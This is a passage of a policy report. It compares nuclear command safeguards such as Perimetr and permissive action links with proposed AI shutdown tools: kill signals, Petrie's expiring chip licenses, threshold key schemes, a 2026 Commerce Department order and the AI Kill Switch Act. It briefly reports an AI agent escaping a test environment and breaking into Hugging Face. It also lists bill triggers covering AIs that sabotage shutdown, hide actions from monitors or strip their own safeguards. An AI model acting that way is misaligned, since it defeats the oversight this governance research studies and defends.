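Barrett attributes this view to at least one school of thought, including Blair and Hoffman. It is plausible as an account of what the designers wanted, but there is less evidence that the system changed how Soviet or Russian commanders thought. The argument works only if they believed enough missiles would survive a first strike, and many did not. Kalashnikov said that even in 1993 the improvements had not solved the problem he had measured. Surikov told his interviewer that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first in a crisis,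 because the people who knew the systems best did not trust them to survive an attack and respond. Korobushin denied that anyone on his side could have started a nuclear war, but he also said that his forces had prepared only to launch before the enemy's warheads arrived.

A more recent example also counts against the restraint argument. In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general who had led the main staff of the rocket forces in the 1990s, said in an interview that Perimetr was working. He also argued that Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of striking first if the United States put missiles in Europe, because Perimetr could launch only the missiles that survived an American first strike, and few would.

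The other objection is that the Soviets kept Perimetr secret. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine without telling anyone, and the title character points out that it can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. The real system had the same flaw. American intelligence watched the 1984 test without recognizing what it was, and Blair did not describe the system in public until 1993. Perimetr could hardly have discouraged an American president from striking the Soviet leadership in 1985, even though it could have retaliated afterward.

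The secrecy objection does not affect the restraint argument, because a system meant to reassure Soviet generals does not need to be known in Washington. The Soviet Union could also threaten retaliation without revealing Perimetr. Danilevich said that Soviet officials at every level repeated that they would answer even a single American nuclear weapon with full force. He called these statements propaganda, and said that in a real case the leaders would have met to discuss what to do. The public threat therefore did not depend on Perimetr, and by his account the officials who made it did not entirely mean it. The secrecy objection still holds against Perimetr as a deterrent.

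### What Russian officers have said about its present state

In December 1992, Korobushin spoke of the system as something Russia still had. Blair wrote the following year that Russia was spending lavishly to modernize it and kept it on combat alert at all times. This is consistent with Korobushin's remark that the system was off, because its crew and rockets could be ready on combat duty while the General Staff withheld the message that would activate it.

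Perimetr's status in the 1990s is less clear. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel writing in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, claimed that Russia took it off duty in June 1995, at American insistence, as part of the START I arms treaty. The blogger who translated him put a question mark after the claim. The rest of the Russian command system was in trouble around that time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* reports that the "nuclear suitcases" carried by the president and two military leaders were falling into disrepair, and that the central system sometimes dropped into a neutral state in which it couldn't send commands. Russian officials denied that the command system was weakening. These problems don't show what condition Perimetr was in, but a country that struggled to maintain its main command system may well have neglected the backup.

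The clearest official statement came in 2011, when General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the rocket forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimetr existed and was still on combat duty (Ryabikhin 2019, *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*). If Timoshenko was right about 1995, Russia must have brought the system back by 2011. Yesin said in 2018 that Russia had improved it, but he had left his post on the main staff more than twenty years earlier. He did not describe any sensors or say how anyone would activate the system.

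Ryabikhin, who served in the Soviet air force, says Perimetr's characteristics and capabilities are unknown. He repeats an unconfirmed report, without evidence, that its central component uses artificial intelligence software. He also describes a newer command system for the main chain of command, planned for introduction after 2016, that can send orders directly to the missile launchers. This system would speed up orders sent through the main chain of command, but someone would still have to be alive to give them.

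All of these are statements, and no one has published test results or technical records that outsiders could use to check them. Russian officials also have an incentive to say that Perimetr works, because the claim may deter an attack even if it is false. They have begun to use it this way more openly. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, invoked the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump. Trump responded by announcing he had ordered two nuclear submarines into position, although Medvedev had revealed nothing about whether the system still worked.

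## Kill signals and expiring licenses for AI chips

Perimetr's designers planned for the death of the people who give the orders, while designers of AI shutdown systems mostly assume that the authorities are alive and worry about whether a message will reach the hardware. A kill signal works only if it arrives, because the chips keep running until then.

### Sending a stop command

In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the US Congress that shows who might send a kill signal, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful AI systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary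 of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu has since joined the House Democratic leadership and wants the shutdown powers passed before the new Congress sits.

Such an order would go through a private party before it reached any hardware. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) call whoever has technical control of a switch the "intervention owner", and note that this person or organization may not be the developer or owner of the AI. Switches exist at many levels, from a single chip to a whole data center. Before giving an order, an official therefore has to find out where the incident is coming from, which switch would end it with the least disruption, who controls that switch and how to contact them.

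Shutting down the chips at a data center is easy if the operator cooperates. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He thought doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

Officials outside the data center would have more trouble shutting it down. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut a data center's electricity at short notice. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even if they succeeded in cutting the power, the data center might keep running at first, because on-site backup power did this in two recent events when data centers lost their grid connection.

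Companies already send stop commands in software. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt one request, one AI agent or a customer's whole account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous, and the staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Both methods work only where the company controls the servers.

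A chip that receives a kill signal directly must be able to tell a real command from a fake one, usually by checking a digital signature. The authorizer signs the command with a private key that nobody else has, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm signatures but not create them. If the check succeeds, the chip operates its switch. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, by four engineers at Princeton, estimates that the signature check would cause most of the delay, since the switch needs only one tick of the chip's clock. The engineers place the switch where no software can reach it, so an AI model running on the chip cannot disable the switch.

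The command can slow a chip instead of stopping it. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, a common data-center GPU, the Princeton team restricted the chip's access to its fast on-chip memory. Cutting one such memory, the L2 cache, to an eighth of its size slowed prompt processing by up to 80 percent but had almost no effect on how fast the chip generated an answer. Adding delay to the same cache slowed generation by 80 percent but barely affected prompt processing. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a ten-thousandth of a second. An authority unsure about a threat could use such a command to slow a model while people investigated.

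A kill signal works only if it reaches the chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, published in September 2025, the researcher James Petrie rejects kill signals for this reason, arguing that there is no reliable way to send an "off" message to chips that are in unknown places, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet.

A chip escapes government control only if it is both hidden and offline. A kill signal can still reach a hidden chip over the internet, and inspectors who know the building can switch off an offline one. But an owner who wants to escape control can hide the building and unplug the network cable, so a kill signal is a reasonable tool against a misbehaving AI in a cooperative company's data center but a poor one against a smuggler.

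Some of the world's AI chips may already be out of reach. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and identified the buildings that house 15 percent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could verify from public sources, so a government with inspectors and spies would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten still estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

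### Petrie's license cycle

The alternative is a chip that needs a signal to keep running. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-center chip could require a signal from the authorities each minute and stop if none came. This would stop a smuggled chip almost at once, but it would also stop any chip in a building that lost its network connection.

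Offline licensing allows a longer gap between messages. Researchers at RAND and the Center for a New American Security proposed it in January 2024. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide it into three parts: the license, a meter that counts the chip's work, and a "throttling action" that enforces the limit. The scheme is "offline" because the chip checks the license itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that military and industrial sites with no outside connection could receive renewals by physical delivery.

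Petrie's 2025 design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block controls a piece of essential logic, such as the logic for addition or a switch that routes data left or right depending on the first digit of its address. This logic works only while the block has some usage allowance left.

To obtain an allowance, each block generates a nonce, a random number used once. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner forwards them to the authorizer. The authorizer can approve the request by signing a license for each nonce and sending the licenses back. Each block checks that its license matches its current nonce and that the signature is genuine, using a public key that the manufacturer wired permanently into the circuit. If both checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. It subtracts one for every operation it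 permits, and when the allowance reaches zero, it halts the logic it controls.

Without the nonce, an owner could reuse one genuine license forever. Each license is valid for only one nonce, a random number that the block generates, so an old license works again only if the block generates the same nonce twice. Petrie calculates that with 128-bit nonces and about 36 trillion licenses already issued, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about one in ten trillion trillion.

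The scheme also doesn't require trust in the owner, the network or the controller that gathers the nonces. They can delay or lose a license, but they cannot forge one without the authorizer's private key.

The allowance starts at zero every time the chip powers on, because saving the balance through a shutdown would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot, and such memory is hard to build. As a result, even a brief power cut leaves the chip locked until the authorizer signs again.

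### One chip through a day

In one of the paper's calculations, Petrie assumes two licenses per block per day. Suppose that a block performs a billion operations a second and that each license is worth 43.2 trillion operations, or twelve hours of constant work. These two figures are invented for the example. If the operator switches the chip on at six in the morning, the block's day looks like this:

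| Time | Event | Allowance afterwards (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | The chip powers on and the block sends a nonce | 0 |
| 06:05 | The first license arrives and work begins | 43.2 |
| 12:05 | The block has worked for six hours | 21.6 |
| 12:06 | The second license arrives | About 64.8 |
| 18:05 | The block has worked for another six hours | 43.2 |
| 06:05 next day | No further license has arrived | 0 |

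If the authorizer learns at 12:10 that the chip is being used to train a dangerous model, the authorizer can only withhold the next license, and the chip will keep working for almost eighteen hours. A kill signal would stop the chip immediately, provided the signal got through. If someone instead cuts the network cable at 12:10, the chip will also keep working for almost eighteen hours and then stop, because the block can't distinguish a refusal from a broken connection.

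A power failure at 18:05 would erase the remaining 43.2 trillion operations, and the owner would have to apply for a new license before restarting. If the chip stayed on but sat idle overnight, its allowance would last longer than the table shows. Because the license expires through use, the authorizer knows how much more work the chip can do but not when it will stop.

The example follows a single block. In a real chip, busy blocks would run out before quiet ones, and the first block to halt could spoil the chip's calculations. The operator would therefore have to renew the license before the busiest block ran out.

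### The firmware version

Petrie (2024) had proposed a simpler version a year and a half earlier in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. It would add licensing to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. It needs no new circuits. It has one check for the whole chip instead of thousands, which makes it quicker to introduce but easier to attack.

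A license in this version is a small file containing one chip's identity, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example grants a quadrillion cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use in just under eight days. When the chip starts up, the firmware checks for a license with a valid signature, the right chip's identity and a serial number higher than any used before. If it finds one, it records the serial number, adds the cycles to the meter and lets the chip run. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license.

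The serial number replaces the nonce used in the hardware version, so the authorizer can issue licenses in advance and the chip can store several to avoid interrupting its work. But an owner could then hoard licenses and keep going for weeks after the authorizer had stopped issuing them. In the hardware version, an owner cannot stockpile licenses because each one is tied to a number that the block has just generated. An owner could still build up a large allowance in a chip that stays on, though, if the authorizer carelessly signed every request.

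Memory is another constraint. The firmware needs a permanent record of used licenses, and the safest place for it is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can blow but never restore. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each license uses one fuse, a chip with a hundred spare fuses and eight-day licenses would run out after about two years of constant work. Larger licenses would make the fuses last longer, but the authorizer would have to wait longer for a chip to stop.

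The firmware version is more convenient for sites deliberately cut off from the internet. The owner sends the authorizer a list of chip identities, by email if necessary, and after that the only transfers are licenses coming in. The hardware version requires the site to send out about 10 kilobytes of fresh nonces for each renewal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that this may worry operators who isolate their data centers to prevent leaks. Petrie had already mentioned a similar exchange of random numbers in 2024, as a fallback for chips without secure memory.

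Petrie estimated in April 2024 that developers could produce a proof of concept of the firmware in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that chips could have it within a year. Nvidia's documentation suggested that the H100, then its leading AI chip, already had the necessary security features. Better-protected hardware would follow in two to four years. The firmware and the later hardware could use the same license format, so a regulator could set up its approval process once.

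### What exists so far

That first deadline passed without a product. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), published two years after Petrie's estimate, states that offline licensing does not exist on current hardware and that engineers cannot add it to chips that lack certain firmware. This is consistent with Petrie's claim, which covered only chips with the right features, but it means that many chips now in use could never receive the update.

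*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is the fullest survey of the published proposals. It rates twenty mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Hardware off-switches like Petrie's security blocks are rated "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Cryptographic licensing is rated "near-term" if it builds on the security features that commercial chips already have, but "requires R&D" if it has to withstand a hostile state. The ratings are one engineer's reading of the literature, and Ansari chose the more cautious figure where sources disagreed.

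Ansari rates only one closely related tool as deployable today, which is a cloud company's ability to suspend a customer's account or limit the number of chips it may use. Cloud companies do both routinely. This is a kill signal sent through the company's own management software. It doesn't reach customers who own their chips, and a customer can move to a provider in another country.

License-controlled chips exist as a commercial product. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy a license to unlock certain functions of a processor, and Ansari and O'Gara and colleagues both cite it as similar to offline licensing. RAND's version closely resembles it, since a GPU with an expired license would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel's product is good evidence that a manufacturer can put part of a chip behind a license, but weaker evidence that the lock would hold against an owner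 with a billion dollars at stake, because Intel's customers stand to lose only some features.

Princeton's July 2026 work on throttling is the most concrete engineering since Ansari's survey, but it too is a simulation. A leading chip company that started now would have a design in 18 months to four years, according to estimates Ansari cites. Enough chips would be in use about four years later, between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

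A chip company would also have to be willing to build these controls into its chips. Nvidia opposes built-in kill switches, calling them "single points of failure." It compares them to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with a back door for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia prefers optional software that the customer controls. Such software would help a customer whose chips were stolen, but it could not restrain the customer.

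Congress could overrule the company, but the Chip Security Act, which it is now considering, covers where chips are and doesn't call for a mechanism to stop them. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the act is one of three chip-security bills that may become part of the annual defense bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes a committee draft that would count periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism", so exporters might comply without changing the chip. Reliable tracking would make it easier to find a chip and cut its power, but a missing chip would still run.

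### Matching the chips to the nuclear systems

The field's inconsistent terms make comparisons harder. Petrie calls the 2025 design an off-switch, and Ansari calls it the most detailed design for a hardware kill switch, although it works by license and nobody switches the chip off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat kill switches and firmware licensing as separate tools. Of eight proposals for international AI agreements, they found kill switches in four and licensing in three, with only one proposal including both. They count *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) as offering only licensing, but it also suggests hardware that could shut down very large clusters remotely or automatically. Using both tools makes sense because a kill signal quickly stops the chips it reaches, and an expiring license eventually stops the chips the signal can't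 reach.

Two questions separate the designs more clearly than their names do: what happens when no message comes, and which act requires a code.

| Design | What does silence cause? | Which act needs a code? |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | The weapon stays as it is, normally locked | Unlocking the weapon, the dangerous act |
| Perimetr, once activated | A launch order, if the system also detects nuclear explosions | Activation in advance; the launch needs no further code from the leadership |
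| Kill signal | The hardware keeps running | Stopping the hardware, the protective act |
| Expiring license | The hardware stops when its allowance runs out | Running the hardware, with a new code for every renewal |

The entry for Perimetr follows Blair's account. If the duty officers have real discretion, as Yarynich and Hoffman say, silence gives them the power to launch but does not trigger a launch by itself.

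With both the kill signal and the PAL, a high authority sends a code and the hardware checks it. The expiring license and the Dead Hand both react when messages stop. Pairing the designs by these similarities is wrong, and it would make the license look like the reckless option.

If an attacker blocks every message, a weapon with a PAL stays locked and a chip that needs a license stops running when the license expires. Blocking a kill signal leaves hardware that nobody can stop, which is what a smuggler or an escaped AI would want. If Perimetr is active, blocking communications meets one of its conditions for a nuclear launch. Forgery is more dangerous with licenses and PALs, because a forged license or code unlocks the chip or weapon, while a forged kill signal only stops some computers.

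An expiring license is therefore a dead-man switch in form, like Perimetr, but it defaults to inaction like a PAL, since the hardware does nothing without the right code. The kill signal resembles the command disablement system on some American weapons rather than the PAL, because both do nothing until someone triggers them.

A PAL prevents only the arming of a weapon, whereas Petrie's blocks, without a valid license, stop all of a chip's work, most of which is harmless. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests that later versions might license only particular models or approved tasks, but nobody has designed this in detail.

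A PAL stays unlocked after one code, while a license needs new codes for as long as the chip is in use. A PAL built like Petrie's blocks would relock a bomb some hours after the crew unlocked it, unless headquarters sent another code. A crew that lost contact with headquarters during a war would then be unable to use a weapon that the President had already released.

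## Who holds the authority to unlock, launch or stop

A lock cannot check whether the person who sent a code had the right to send it, so governments rely on law, procedure and control over who knows the code. In the American nuclear system, the president has the authority to order a strike but does not hold the codes that unlock the weapons.

### The President's card

The US President carries a card, nicknamed the biscuit, printed with identification codes. To order a nuclear strike, the President would contact a military command center and prove their identity by giving the characters the duty officer asks for. After the President chooses a war plan, the command center turns the choice into a short coded message to the crews. The message carries the codes that unlock the weapons and lets the crews confirm that the order is genuine.

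There are good reasons to keep the unlock codes off the card. Different groups of weapons have different codes, and technicians change them, so a complete list would be long and often out of date. If the President had the only copy, an assassin could disable the arsenal. The card is also easy to lose. When a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in March 1981, hospital staff cut off his clothes, and the FBI took them as evidence, along with the card. Because the card held no unlock codes, nobody could have used it to unlock a bomb, though it might have helped an impostor pass for the President.

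Under this arrangement, military staff hold the codes but have no authority to use them. Only procedure and the presence of colleagues stop them from sending a false order.

The identification codes also verify only the caller's identity. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force pulled him from the course and later discharged him. The two-person rule covers everyone who handles the weapons, but no second official has to agree to the president's decision. The secretary of defense can advise against a strike but cannot veto it.

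### Copies, halves and advance permission

Extra copies of the unlock codes guard against a strike on headquarters but make theft easier. The United States set up several command posts, including an aircraft that Strategic Air Command kept in the air around the clock from 1961 to 1990.

If two officers each know half of a four-digit code, neither can open the lock immediately, but the code is lost if either of them dies. Splitting the code also protects less than it seems to, because each officer has only a hundred possible codes left to try.

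The Minuteman force uses a scheme between these extremes. Two officers in each underground launch center must turn keys at the same time, and the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both. According to Blair, who was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, five such crews share control of fifty missiles, and any two crews can launch them all. One rogue crew therefore can't start a war, but blocking the President's order would require four of the five crews to refuse.

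President Eisenhower approved pre-delegation in 1957, and senior commanders received their instructions in 1959. The instructions allowed them to use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the President, a phrase Feaver and Geers quote in their title. Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement.

Advance permission depends heavily on the judgment of the people who receive it. General Thomas Power led Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964, when its bombers and missiles had few coded locks. A general who served under him later said he had worried that Power was not stable and could launch the force under certain conditions.

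The instructions can also be bad. Until October 1968, the standing plan called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even a conventional or accidental one. The Johnson administration then narrowed the plan. Permission given in advance has to cover situations that nobody has seen yet. This was also true of the codes that the Soviet General Staff could release early to Perimetr's radio station.

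### Eight zeros

In 2004 Blair wrote that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command had installed the locks on Minuteman missiles but set every code to 00000000. He recalled that crews had to confirm, as part of the launch checklist, that the panel showed only zeros. According to Blair, the command worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock that might delay an authorized one, and it did not activate the locks properly until 1977. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, had pushed for the locks and believed they were in use. When Blair told him about the zeros in 2004, McNamara was shocked and wanted to know who had authorized them.

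In a reply to Congress that became public in January 2014, the Air Force denied that anyone had ever enabled a Minuteman missile with a code of eight zeros.

Blair's account is more detailed than the Air Force's short official denial, and he worked with the panels himself. But he wrote it about thirty years after he left the job, and later writers who repeat the story seem to depend on him, so they add little support. Both statements could be literally true, because a lock could have been set to zero for years without anyone enabling a missile. The Air Force clearly meant to reject the whole story, though, and no public document settles the dispute.

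If Blair is right, the lock worked as designed. An eight-digit code has a hundred million possible values, but it gives no protection when every crew knows it. The remaining safeguards would have been procedural, mainly the rule that two crews had to act. A lock's strength depends on how people handle its code, and those people may care more about readiness than about the risk the lock addresses.

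### Three signatures out of five

Petrie's chip design separates authority from codes in a similar way. The chips accept any license signed with the right private key, and someone has to decide who controls that key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* leaves this question out of scope, but mentions domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as possibilities.

Suppose five regulators each hold one share of the signing key, and any quorum of three can produce a valid signature. Suppose also that each regulator is available 90 percent of the time, and that an attacker has a 1 percent chance of compromising any given share.

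The chance that at least three regulators are available is the sum of the chances for exactly three, four and five:

(10 × 0.9³ × 0.1²) + (5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1) + 0.9⁵ = 0.0729 + 0.3281 + 0.5905 ≈ 0.991

A valid license is therefore possible 99.1 percent of the time. The same formula, with 0.01 in place of 0.9 and 0.99 in place of 0.1, gives the chance that an attacker has at least three shares, which is about 1 in 100,000. The group is available more often than any one regulator and is much harder to compromise.

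Other quorums give different results:

| Signatures needed | Valid authorization possible | Chance of a forged one | Refusals that block an authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 1 in 20 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 1 in 1,000 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 1 in 20 million | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |

The top row is like storing a full copy of a weapon's code at each of five bases, and the bottom row is like splitting the code into five parts. The multiparty scheme for training runs that Sastry and colleagues discuss belongs in the bottom row because every party has to sign.

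The last column means something different for an expiring license than for a kill signal. If four of five regulators must sign each license renewal, any two can stop the chips by refusing, once the current allowance runs out. If four of five must sign a kill signal, stopping the chips takes four regulators, and any two can keep them running. A government that mainly wants to be able to halt dangerous training should therefore prefer the license, while one that fears a rival might shut down its data centers should prefer the kill signal. With a threshold of three of five, stopping the chips takes three regulators under either design.

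An attacker may also want to stop chips rather than unlock them. Under a four-of-five license, the attacker would have to prevent two regulators from signing, either by coercing them or by destroying their shares and any backups. Copying the shares is not enough, because the rightful holders could still sign.

All these figures assume that failures are independent, which they often aren't. The regulators might buy the same signing equipment, or all follow the lead of one powerful government. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single flaw in shared equipment exposes all five shares. The chance of a forged license under the three-of-five rule is then about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the figure in the table. This is a common-cause failure, one event that defeats several safeguards at once. Choosing regulators that use different equipment and answer to different governments may therefore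 help more than adding a sixth or seventh regulator.

### Stolen signing keys

An attacker with the complete private key could issue unlimited licenses. The thousands of security blocks in each chip would not help, because a license signed with a stolen key passes every check.

Petrie proposes a quorum as one defense against this. Another is to keep the keys at sites with strict physical access controls, in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without revealing the key. Petrie also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft exposes only one batch. American engineers limited the damage from a leaked PAL code in the same way. But batch keys help much less if the authorizer stores them all in one room.

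A PAL is easier to secure again after a leak, because technicians can give the weapon a new code. Petrie wires the public key permanently into the chip so that nobody can replace it, by accident or on purpose. That includes the authorizer, even after the matching private key is stolen. Every chip in the affected batch would then accept the thief's licenses for the rest of its working life, unless someone found the chip and removed it.

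While the full key is still safe, the regulators can issue new shares of the same private key, which makes the old shares useless and leaves the public key in the chips unchanged. Replacing shares matters because thefts can go unnoticed and add up. If each share has a 1 percent chance of theft every year and nobody replaces the shares, the chance that thieves hold at least three of the five after ten years is about 1 in 130.

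Petrie also recommends storing encrypted backups of the signing keys in several places, in case an attacker tries to destroy every key. Each backup gives an attacker another chance to steal the keys, so the authorizer has the same problem as a general deciding how many command posts should have the codes.

### The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026

The most prominent AI shutdown of 2026 resulted from a government letter and required no stolen key or signal to a chip. The AI company Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required an export license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to the company's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. (An export license is a legal permit, unrelated to the signed licenses that Petrie's chips would check.) News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to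 Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

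Lutnick had the authority, or claimed it, and Anthropic had the technical means. The shutdown was worldwide because the company could not carry out anything narrower in time, not because he had literally ordered it. The designers of later PALs had dealt with a similar problem by letting a single code unlock only a chosen group of weapons.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what prompted the order. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards, that the result could work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Neither side published enough evidence for outsiders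 to decide who was right.

The legal basis was also doubtful. The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order covered all foreign nationals, and that someone who sends prompts to a model never receives its software. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote access to cloud software as outside export control. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order.

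The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, it allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, it withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access returned the next day.

Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter" based on contested facts and personality conflicts, although he thought a legal case for it was at least plausible. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts."

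Testimony in July supported part of this criticism. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risk itself, and that companies now knew it had tools to limit the spread of their models. Even if he is right that the order was lawful without a wider review, it meant that one department could take a product away from users worldwide without publishing a standard or showing its evidence.

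*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a review agency with graduated responses. A narrow flaw in a model's safeguards might require a patch and monitoring, and only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. The agency would have 72 hours for an emergency review and 30 days to issue a written decision, and the restriction would lapse if it missed a deadline.

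### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran introduced their shutdown bill on July 23. Earlier that week, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The July 13 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), posted on Lieu's website, covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. Its operator must also offer it to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this excludes a new model in its first year, when developers know least about how it behaves. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close this gap, because the bill requires the department to update these definitions every year.

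The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The AI system, or someone else, sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
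- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by removing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own model weights, the numbers that make up the model.

Only the second trigger requires actual harm. A single hidden action with no consequences could meet the third, so the Secretary would have wide discretion over when to act. But the Secretary could issue an emergency order only after an incident had occurred, not on evidence that one was likely. The department could still require companies to prepare graduated responses to a credible risk.

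The Secretary would have to consult two other officials but would not need their agreement, so the Secretary would decide alone, as the President does with nuclear weapons. The company would keep the technical means of shutdown. The Secretary would therefore have authority without direct technical control, just as the President does not hold the enabling code.

The bill has safeguards that the June order lacked. The response must be proportionate to the incident, and the Secretary must report the reasons for it to Congress. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, and the department must verify that the company has complied. A company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

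The order stays in force while the company asks the department to reconsider. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders, so the system stays off if officials do not respond, whereas under Rasser's proposal it would eventually be allowed back on. The bill's rule is safer if the danger is real, but Rasser's gives a company more protection against an official who shuts down its product and then ignores its appeal.

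The June order would probably have been hard to justify under this bill. Commerce was worried about people getting around a model's safeguards, but the four triggers mostly concern what the AI system itself does. A determined Secretary might still argue that a model without working safeguards was acting against its developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting.

The bill would also not have covered the Hugging Face breach that preceded it. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing," meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a company could argue that an AI that escapes is no longer being tested. Even then, an unreleased model would fall outside the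 coverage rules.

Enforcement depends on the company's cooperation, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports. The maximum penalty for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day. A company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion takes in more than that each day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to turn off its main product. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could seek a court order.

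In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, had planned his own kill switch bill in September, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it had no timetable for a vote. Unless Congress acts, an official who wants to stop an AI model will have to rely on laws written for other purposes, as Lutnick did in June.

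## Resistance to tampering

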